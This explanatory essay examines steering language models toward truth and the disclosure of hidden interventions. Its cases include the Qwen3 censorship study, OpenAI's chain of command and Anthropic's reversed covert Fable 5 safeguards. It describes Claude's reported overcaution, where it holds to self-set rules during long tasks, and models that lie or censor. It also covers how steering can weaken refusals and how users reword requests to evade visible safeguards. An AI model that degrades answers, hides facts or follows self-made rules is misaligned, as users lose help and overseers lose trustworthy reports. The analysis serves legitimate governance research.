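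Confidentiality is similar. A shop's assistant may decline to reveal next month's prices, but it shouldn't tell a customer that no change is planned if one is. Evans and colleagues suggest that users probe such cases with follow-up questions, such as "Is that everything you know about the topic?", which they call truthfulness amplification. An assistant that has only withheld the prices can answer no and still keep them secret, but one that has lied must either admit it or lie again. The method is less useful when the secret's existence is also confidential.

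### Contested questions

Economists disagree about whether minimum wages reduce employment, so a developer has no agreed answer to steer a model toward, but it can still judge how confident the model's answer should be. Evans and colleagues would treat a flat statement that a high minimum wage does not reduce employment as negligent. They would allow a model to say that minimum wages don't seem to reduce employment much in most places, if it added that many people disagree. They would even let a model suggest that the Earth is flat if it made clear that almost every scientist thinks otherwise. They reason that the consensus is sometimes wrong, and people need to hear alternatives to find that out.

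OpenAI takes a related position in the October 2026 edition of its Model Spec. *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company's models may take a side when a user asks them to but should otherwise approach questions objectively. Steering makes this objectivity harder to guarantee. Siu and colleagues found that even steering against hallucination shifted models' political answers.

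### When the user asks for no comments

The user in the Model S example told the model to keep to what the request outlined. Chen and colleagues deliberately built their work requests from a task background, an output specification and "a scope instruction discouraging unsolicited commentary". So some of what looked like suppression was obedience, though the study's rates don't show how much. Running the same requests without the scope instruction would help separate the two.

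A model that follows its instructions may still have done the wrong thing. People who ask for no extra comments usually want to avoid chatter, and someone writing a literature review would almost certainly want to know that a date in it is wrong. The model could write the passage as requested and add one line after it to correct the date. Silence is easier to defend if an extra line would break a program that reads the output, or if the user already knows that the claim is false.

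Chen and colleagues' steering direction captures everything that differs between a false claim on its own and one in a work request, including the effect of the scope instruction, which tells the model to keep quiet. Steering along this direction may therefore make the model behave partly as if the user had never given that instruction. If so, the steered model would also add unwanted comments to requests that contain no errors.

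### What OpenAI and Anthropic ask of their models

OpenAI treats faithfulness to human intent as the foundation of the five values in its October Model Spec. Constantin describes this as understanding what people actually want instead of following instructions word for word. A model may not overrule the user on that basis, though. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes OpenAI's warning that a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants" undermines human agency. The model should bring up facts the user may have overlooked and leave the decision to the user. In the Model S case, that would mean mentioning 2012 and letting the user choose whether to change the text.

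OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) list an August change to the Spec that clarifies how models should handle false or unsupported premises. The company also admits that its models don't yet fully follow the Spec, so a model's silence about an error may not be what OpenAI intended.

According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), honesty and transparency in OpenAI's Model Spec mean being truthful about what the model knows, does and is uncertain about. In Evans and colleagues' terms, this is closer to honesty than to truthfulness, because it refers to the model's own knowledge. Anyone checking compliance must therefore decide what counts as the model knowing something, which is the problem Herrmann and Levinstein describe.

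Mowshowitz contrasts the focus on character and virtue in Anthropic's constitution for Claude with OpenAI's principles and rules of action, and thinks the October update widened the difference. The two approaches probably lead to the same reply about the wrong date, since an honest assistant would mention the error even without a rule about false premises. They seem to differ more over internal correction. A company that wants its model to follow a rule about accuracy could see steering as a way to enforce it, but one that wants the model to have an honest character has less reason to be satisfied, because a true answer that depends on a steering vector is weak evidence of that character.

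### Who may override whom

OpenAI settles conflicts between instructions with a chain of command, which had five levels in the 2025 edition of the Spec. Root rules rank highest. They come only from the Spec and its policies, and no message can override them. System rules, which also come from OpenAI, rank second. Next are instructions from "developers", meaning businesses that build applications on OpenAI's models, and then instructions from users. Guidelines rank last, and context alone can override them. For example, a request for a realistic pirate permits swearing. Mowshowitz describes the hierarchy in the October edition as fundamentally unchanged.

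In March 2026, OpenAI said it doesn't train its models to obey only the instructions that fit its own view of what is good for society, because that would put the company "in the position of adjudicating morality at a very broad level". A company that steers every answer toward what it has labeled correct takes on a similar role for facts. That role is objectionable on questions like the effects of a minimum wage, though hardly on the launch date of a car.

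A steering vector has no rank in the chain of command. An instruction reaches the model as text, so the model can consider who sent it and compare it with higher rules. Under the October edition, the model should also flag disagreements. A vector changes the activations the model uses to make these comparisons, and it can weaken refusals that no message is supposed to override. In practice, whoever controls the activations outranks everyone who can only send messages. That is OpenAI for its commercial models, and anyone who runs the model if it is open.

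This matters most when the model is right and the developer is wrong. The model can object to a view the developer gives as an instruction, and somebody may then check the facts. If the developer imposes that view with a vector instead, the model may never object, and the developer loses its best chance of discovering the mistake.

Governments can also override a company. OpenAI's 2025 edition says that in products such as ChatGPT, customisation and localisation should never override anything above the guideline level, except to comply with the law. OpenAI also promises more transparency when it adapts its models significantly to local laws. In a country whose laws require censorship, the legal exception could permit the kind of gap between what a model knows and what it says that Chinese developers have trained into their models.

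### A gap the developer wanted

Casademunt and colleagues studied that case in March 2026, using two Qwen3 models and 90 questions on 12 politically sensitive topics. In one reply, a model wrote that the Chinese government had always protected Uyghur cultural traditions, but on other attempts it described restrictions on them. The premises of the moral argument fit well here, because outsiders can tell that the first reply is false, readers may rely on it, and partial remedies exist. But if the developer's labels defined "correct", the false reply would count as correct and the true one as an error.

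The answer key therefore has to come from evidence outside the company that trained the model. In this study, it came from other companies' models. The researchers asked OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini each question 20 times, kept the facts that appeared in at least three replies, and had Google's Gemini 3 Flash verify them. This produced more than 1,500 facts. A large historical record supports such a key for the 1989 protests. If American models share a bias on a question, though, the same procedure would put that bias into the key.

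Truthful examples in the prompt and fine-tuning for honesty worked well, and so did having the model continue a plain text instead of replying in its usual chat format. After honesty training, the smaller model revealed 73% of the facts over ten replies per question, compared with 26% before. It must have known these facts already, because the training had nothing to do with the censored topics. The plain-text format and the examples also worked on three much larger Chinese models, including DeepSeek-R1.

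Some of these methods may have worked more by disrupting the models' tendency to hide things than by encouraging honesty. Filling the prompt with ordinary chat and fine-tuning on a standard set of chat examples also made the models more truthful.

The study also shows a limit of follow-up questions. When the researchers showed a censored model its own reply as if another model had written it, it detected falsehoods almost as well as an uncensored model. But when they asked the smaller model directly whether its last reply had been inaccurate, it said yes more often after truthful replies than after false ones, so a user would have done better to ignore its answers.

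A stricter rule against falsehoods would not end censorship. Qwen3 could decline to discuss Tiananmen and still meet the narrow standard that Evans and colleagues propose, which allows silence. The objection to that silence has to rest on something else, such as people's interest in knowing their own country's history.

### The same tool in a censor's hands

A censor could use the same steering method with almost no changes. If the direction d is the difference between averages over true and false answers, swapping the labels turns it into −d. The rest of the calculation stays the same, so no one can tell from the method whether its user is correcting lies or producing them.

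Censoring a model may be easier than correcting it, because a fixed vector is better at changing habits than at correcting facts, and a censor can accept the same empty reply every time. A detector could switch the vector on only for certain topics, which would leave scores on ordinary tests almost unchanged. A state could use this method to hide a massacre, and a company could use it just as easily to hide a product's defects.

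Evans and colleagues worry that political interests could capture whatever body judges the truth of AI statements and use it for propaganda or censorship. To reduce the risk, they would have the body concentrate on egregious falsehoods, let the people behind a challenged statement present evidence for it, publish as much of its reasoning as possible and treat many rulings as provisional. A developer could take the same precautions with the labels used to train a probe, but they offer little protection if the developer is the censor, since it would be judging its own labels.

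Defenders of steering can reply that ordinary training already lets developers control what a model says. Developers choose the data, write the guidelines for the people who rate answers and decide which behaviour to reward. The Qwen3 models were censored through training, without a steering vector. Hidden instructions in a prompt can also change a model's answers for one topic or one country. If these powers are acceptable, it seems odd to object to steering because a censor might use it.

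This reply shows that steering makes a power developers already have easier to use and harder to trace. Training left evidence in Qwen3's weights, and outsiders could download them and question the model until the suppressed facts came out. A vector that a company applies on its own servers leaves no trace in the weights, and the company can switch it off during an inspection. A hidden prompt is just as easy to remove, but if it leaks, anyone can read the instructions. A leaked vector is a list of numbers, so someone would have to run the model with and without it to find out what it was for.

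## What should users be told?

A company that steers a model on its own servers can easily do so without telling anyone. In June 2026, Anthropic announced that it was using hidden interventions, including steering, on a commercial model. The interventions were meant to weaken certain answers, not correct them, but some of the objections also apply to hidden corrections.

### The Claude Fable 5 episode

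On 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 with a 319-page system card, a document that describes a model's tests and safeguards. If a classifier detected a request about hacking or dangerous biology, the less capable Claude Opus 4.8 answered instead, and the user saw a notice. Willison (2026), in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*, quotes Anthropic's statement that its safeguards for requests to help develop frontier language models "will not be visible to the user". Fable would still answer, but Anthropic would make it less effective through "prompt modification, steering vectors, or parameter-efficient fine-tuning", the last of which trains only a small part of the model.

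The restriction covered work such as designing AI chips and building the systems that train large models. Anthropic estimated that it would affect about 0.03% of traffic, mostly from fewer than 0.1% of organizations. The company said it worried about speeding up other developers whose models might pose similar risks without similar safeguards. Its terms of service already banned using Claude to develop competing models.

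Researchers objected within hours. Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, reports that Jeremy Howard, head of the research group Fast.ai, accused Anthropic of keeping its best model for its own AI research while sabotaging everyone else's. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, said the policy strengthened the argument that talk of AI safety is a cover for monopoly. Nathan Lambert, who researches open models, thought Anthropic was entitled to use visible safeguards, but argued in Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* that a model that becomes less intelligent without notifying its user is misaligned.

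Anthropic reversed the policy on 10 June and apologised for making "the wrong tradeoff". It kept the restriction but made it visible, so flagged requests would fall back to Opus 4.8 with a notice. *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that the company also cited national security, saying that foreign adversaries could use Claude to improve their chips. According to KIberblick's *Claude als Saboteur?* (2026), an Anthropic employee later said that the hidden version had run for the first two days after launch.

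Anthropic published a revised system card on 11 June. The company's apps now show users which model handled their request. Software that calls the model directly gets a refusal with a machine-readable reason, unless its developer has chosen an automatic fallback. Anthropic also disclosed that early prototypes of the hidden safeguards had caused repeated reasoning failures, so even the model's developer had trouble limiting one ability without harming others.

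### Objections to a correction that helps

Lambert's complaint about secretly making a model worse doesn't apply to correcting its factual errors. Someone who asks when the Model S launched presumably wants the right date. Ball's complaint about monopoly also has little to do with such questions, although it would apply if a company used "corrections" to make its model's answers more favorable to the company's products.

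The other objections are harder to dismiss. One is that users can't judge how far to rely on a system that changes without their knowledge. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) distinguishes trust, an attitude, from reliance, a choice about what to do. If a correction is always on, a user who checks the answers learns how accurate the corrected system is, which is what she needs to know. But if the correction covers only some questions, checking those answers may mislead her about the rest. Suppose it raises accuracy on drug interactions from 70% to 90%. A nurse who checks 50 of these answers and finds 45 right may rely on the model just as much for doses, where the correction never switches on and only 70% of answers are right.

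Users also can't report mistakes they don't know about. A Fable user whose harmless request set off the classifier would have received a weaker answer with no sign that anything was wrong. When a correction spoils a right answer, the user is in the same position. In the earlier example of a detector that decides when to steer, the correction fixed 2.4 answers in 100 and broke 0.9. That is a clear gain overall, but it still breaks 9,000 answers in a million, and the users who receive them don't know that steering caused the errors. The developer therefore loses complaints that could show where the detector misfires.

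Hidden corrections are at least as bad for researchers as hidden limits. Camargo (2026), in *The Invisible Editorial Layer*, notes that a model with the same name can behave differently on two dates because its operator changed something around it. If a researcher measures a model's accuracy in March and the company replaces its steering vector in April, nobody can reproduce the result in May. The researcher may also credit the model's training with an improvement that came from the vector.

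Finally, the earlier worry about censorship applies even to helpful corrections, because a company can use the same tools for other purposes, or a government can pressure it to do so.

### Is a visible correction easier to evade?

Anthropic had a practical reason for hiding the Fable safeguards. *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) quotes the company's explanation that visible safeguards "can be probed, so they have to be robust", and making them robust takes time. Hidden safeguards can target requests more narrowly, which Anthropic said let it launch quickly with very few false positives. When it made the safeguards visible, it warned users to expect more false positives.

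This argument is serious when someone wants to get past the safeguard. A person who wants forbidden help with designing a chip can reword her request until the notice disappears, and then she knows that the full model is answering. Without the notice, she would have to judge from the answer whether Anthropic had weakened it, which is difficult if she doesn't know how to do the work herself.

Users rarely try to evade factual corrections, because someone who asks for a date has no reason to avoid the right one. The developer doesn't need to widen the detector to catch evasive wording, so making the correction visible to users shouldn't add false positives.

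One exception might be a manufacturer that wants chatbots to repeat a false claim about its product. It could post several versions of the claim online to find one that the detector misses. Hiding the correction wouldn't stop this, because the manufacturer could read the chatbots' answers and see whether they contain the claim. A changed fact is much easier to spot than a slight drop in code quality. The case for secrecy is therefore weak for factual corrections, even if it is reasonable for some safeguards against misuse.

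### Why answers alone can't reveal steering

Unless a company discloses whether it steers its model, outsiders may be unable to tell from the model's answers. Camargo calls this the Inference Attribution Problem (inference means running a trained model). A biased or unusually accurate answer could come from the weights, a hidden prompt, retrieved documents, steering, or a change to the output scores.

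His proof concerns the output scores, or logits. Adding *s* to a token's logit multiplies its probability by eˢ, before the system rescales all the probabilities to add up to 1. Suppose a model is asked about Barack Obama's birthplace, and the operator wants to change its answer probabilities from the original values below to the served ones. For simplicity, each answer is one token.

| Answer | Original probability | Amount added to the logit | Served probability |
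|---|---|---|---|
| Chicago | 0.60 | ln(0.15/0.60) = −1.39 | 0.15 |
| Honolulu | 0.30 | ln(0.80/0.30) = 0.98 | 0.80 |
| Others | 0.10 | ln(0.05/0.10) = −0.69 | 0.05 |

Another company could train a model that produces the same probabilities as the served system without adding anything to its logits. Someone could not tell from the answers which system had altered logits, no matter how many times they asked both this question.

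The same calculation works for any other target. If P(w) is the original probability of a token and Q(w) the one the operator wants, the operator adds

s(w) = ln(Q(w)/P(w))

and the new probability is P(w)·Q(w)/P(w) = Q(w). The only condition is that the original model gives some probability to every token that the operator wants to appear.

Camargo extends this conclusion to hidden prompts and activation steering by analogy. A single fixed steering vector is less flexible than the method in the proof, since it can't produce every possible set of probabilities for every question. But an outsider who doesn't know which method the company uses can't exploit that limit. She also can't use the theorem that steering puts a model in states no prompt can produce, because she would need to see the activations.

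An outside auditor with a copy of the original weights can ask the original and deployed models the same questions and measure how their answers differ. A difference could come from a newer version of the model or a different sampling setting, so the auditor would still have to find the cause. Camargo claims that major companies could secretly steer their models for political or commercial reasons, but not that any of them do.

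*One AI Company's 'Overcaution' Seems to Be Many Users' 'Sabotage'* (Pearl, 2026) describes a wave of complaints from users in November that Claude was deliberately spoiling machine learning projects. Edwin Wee Arbus, an Anthropic spokesperson, replied that the company doesn't degrade answers about AI research when serving the model. He said Anthropic had limited some of Claude Fable 5.2's research skills in training, which left it roughly as capable in those areas as Claude Opus 5.5. He attributed some other complaints to "overcaution", in which Claude sticks too rigidly to rules it has set itself during long tasks.

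KIberblick reports that one developer compared a model that Claude had supervised through 24,000 training steps with one that Google's Gemini Neon had trained for only 4,000. Even if the second model was clearly better, the developer couldn't tell why from the comparison. Claude may have made ordinary mistakes, followed a rule of its own, lacked a skill that Anthropic had limited in training, or been subject to a hidden intervention. Arbus ruled out a hidden intervention, but users can't check. The June episode probably made his denial harder to believe, since he had to point out that some circulating screenshots came from the outdated Fable 5 system card.

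### Pledges about the running system

*Notes on Inference Integrity*, from the research organisation Forethought, argues that companies should make commitments about the whole system that answers users. Anthropic's constitution says Claude should help as well as it can or make clear where it is falling short. The hidden safeguards pushed Fable towards giving less than its best help without saying so, and they did this without any change to the constitution. Forethought warns that a company could also make a model less honest on sensitive questions, or apply a change only to members of one political party or to a single person.

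Forethought proposes that companies pledge not to use undisclosed interventions that switch on under certain conditions and "degrade or alter answers". Disclosure would have to be prominent, so a new paragraph deep in a system card would not be enough. Employees who discovered a breach could then reasonably blow the whistle, as they could if the company violated its published rules for the model. Forethought admits that such promises give rather weak protection and expects outside verification to replace them.

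The pledge covers any altered answer, so it would apply to a correction that switches on when a probe detects a likely error, however helpful the correction is. The developer could still use the correction, but not in secret. But the pledge would not cover a fixed vector that the developer adds to every token, because adding it doesn't depend on any condition. A developer could also fold the vector into the weights and truthfully say that nothing intervenes while the model runs.

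Forethought's other proposal avoids this gap. A company would publish a "system spec" describing how the complete system should behave, or declare that its existing rules for the model apply equally to every deployment. The promise would then cover the answers users receive, whether a vector sits in the weights or in the software around them.

### Do labels help people rely on the right answers?

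A developer could also label each corrected answer. The experiments described here didn't test such a label, but they tested similar ones that show how confident a model is.

In *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) showed each of 5,151 American adults a screenshot of one chatbot answer, either right or wrong, to a question about a houseplant, a physics problem or the dose of a blood pressure drug. The wrong medical answer gave a starting dose of 500 mg twice a day instead of 100 mg. Some people saw only the answer, while others also saw source icons or a sign of high or low confidence, such as "85%" or "30%".

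The labels had a small effect. Among people who saw a confidence label, the average accuracy rating on a scale from 1 to 5 was 3.77 with high confidence and 3.62 with low. Whether the answer was right made almost exactly the same difference. The researchers found no evidence that the label's effect depended on whether the answer was right, so a high-confidence label may make a wrong dose look more accurate too. Once people learned whether the answer was right, the type of label no longer affected their trust.

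People also disagreed about what confidence meant. In the researchers' interviews with eight chatbot users, some took a percentage to mean the chance that the answer was right, and others took it to mean the share of the answer that was right. One said high confidence would mean the system had already checked the answer, so she wouldn't need to.

A "corrected" label could easily cause the same misunderstanding. In the earlier example, the detector flags 170 of 1,000 answers. After steering, 105 of the flagged answers are right (62%), compared with 810 of the 830 unflagged ones (98%). A reader who took "corrected" to mean "checked" would put the most trust in the least reliable answers. A label such as "possible error" would be more accurate.

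In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) studied what people do as well as what they think. They gave 192 people eight difficult medical questions along with a language model's answers, four right and four wrong. A quarter of the participants saw no sign of uncertainty. The others saw one score for the whole answer, a score for each step of the reasoning, or red shading on individual words. Everyone could follow links or search the web before choosing a final answer.

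Shading individual words to show uncertainty made people agree with the model more often, in 73.0% of cases compared with 67.4% when no uncertainty was shown. Uncertainty scores for each reasoning step made people check less, with links clicked in 31.8% of cases instead of 55.7% and web searches made in 24.7% instead of 34.2%. None of the displays made people's final answers more accurate. People who saw no uncertainty were right 65.7% of the time, and the other groups between 61.7% and 64.8%, differences that could be due to chance. The model's uncertainty estimates may have been too poor to help, since the researchers deliberately kept the overconfident ones.

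Other studies have had better results with similar displays. *PaperTrail* (2026) cites experiments in which uncertainty marks on words reduced excessive reliance, though they often slowed people down and didn't reliably help them tell when to rely on the model. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) cites earlier work that probably explains why. In that work, confidence scores brought people's trust closer to the system's accuracy but didn't improve their decisions, because people couldn't tell which answers with the same score were right. Readers of a "possible error" label would likewise be unable to tell which 65 of the 170 answers were wrong.

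A more useful label would show what changed, so readers would know exactly what to look up. For example, it could show that the model first gave 2008 as the launch date and that a correction changed it to 2012. The developer would have to generate each flagged answer twice, with and without steering, which in the example means about 17% more answers. A link to evidence might help further. *PaperTrail* also cites a finding that verifiable sources reduce reliance on wrong answers. But the evidence has to be good, since *Signals, Evidence, and Context* notes that citations can increase trust even when they support a claim poorly.

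### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act does not clearly forbid hidden corrections. Article 5 bans subliminal, manipulative or deceptive techniques, but only if they distort people's behaviour and cause harm in the ways the law specifies. Camargo concludes that undisclosed steering doesn't automatically break this rule. A correction that makes answers more accurate would be even less likely to break it. The rule is also poorly suited to small effects, because a slight change in wording may do no measurable harm to any one reader and still matter across millions of them.

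Article 53 of the EU's 2024 AI Act also requires suppliers of general-purpose models to give businesses that build on them documentation that provides a good understanding of the model's capabilities and limitations. Some openly licensed models are exempt. The article doesn't mention steering, but a hospital software company that doesn't know about a steering correction for drug interactions can't fully understand the model's capabilities or limitations, so a supplier would have trouble justifying leaving it out.

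Two other sets of rules offer models for a clearer duty. The EU's Digital Services Act requires some transparency about recommender systems, which choose what people see on online platforms. Camargo suggests that a future law could require companies to disclose any steering that significantly affects which facts or arguments a chatbot favours. The US Federal Trade Commission's guidance on endorsements calls for commercial relationships to be disclosed when they might affect how people interpret a recommendation. If a manufacturer paid for a "correction" that made a chatbot describe its products as more reliable, the same principle would require the chatbot's developer to tell users.

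### Four ways to disclose a correction

No single form of disclosure answers all the objections.

| Form | What people learn | Main benefit | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| System-card entry | That the correction exists and what it covers | Warns researchers and businesses | Few users will read it |
| Mark on each altered answer | That a correction affected this answer | Lets users check it and report errors | Readers may take it as proof of accuracy |
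| Off switch for researchers | What the model answers without the correction | Lets outsiders measure gains and losses | They have to trust that the switch works |
| Outside audit | Whether the running system matches its description | Can trace a behaviour to its cause | Takes time and privileged access |

The Fable episode shows both the value and the limits of a system-card entry. Anthropic disclosed the hidden safeguards in the card, and within a day readers had found the passage and forced a change. But no user could tell from the card whether Anthropic had weakened a particular answer. An entry may still be the best way to inform the public about a correction that is always on, because a mark on every answer carries no information. The entry would be much more useful if it gave the correction and disruption rates, the subjects on which the developer had measured them, and the date of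 the last change.

When a correction switches on only for some answers, developers should also mark those answers. Software needs to receive the mark as well as people, because many programs pass on a model's answer without showing anyone the original. With Anthropic's visible safeguards, software that uses the automatic fallback already receives a record of it with the response. A developer could attach a similar record to a corrected answer, and a hospital's program could then send that answer to a pharmacist.

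An off switch would let researchers ask the same questions with steering at its usual strength and at zero. They would need to repeat each question several times, since models usually choose their words partly at random. They could then count how many answers the correction repairs and how many it breaks, without relying on the developer's figures. They could also reproduce older results if the company kept earlier versions of the vector available. Offering such a switch for factual corrections carries little risk, because it only gives researchers the answers the model would have produced without the correction, but a switch for safeguards against weapons would be riskier.

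The company could still fake the switch, and because of the attribution problem, the model's answers alone might not expose the deception. Under Camargo's remedy, secure hardware would sign and timestamp digital fingerprints of the weights, steering vectors, sampling settings and serving software. A fingerprint is a short code that changes if anyone alters the file it came from. An auditor who had tested one configuration in March could then check whether the company was still running it in June, and the company wouldn't have to publish the vector. The company would also record every change in a log that nobody could alter without leaving a trace.

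A signed fingerprint proves which vector ran, but not whether it makes answers more accurate. A vector used for censorship would have a valid fingerprint too, so the auditor would still have to test what the vector does.
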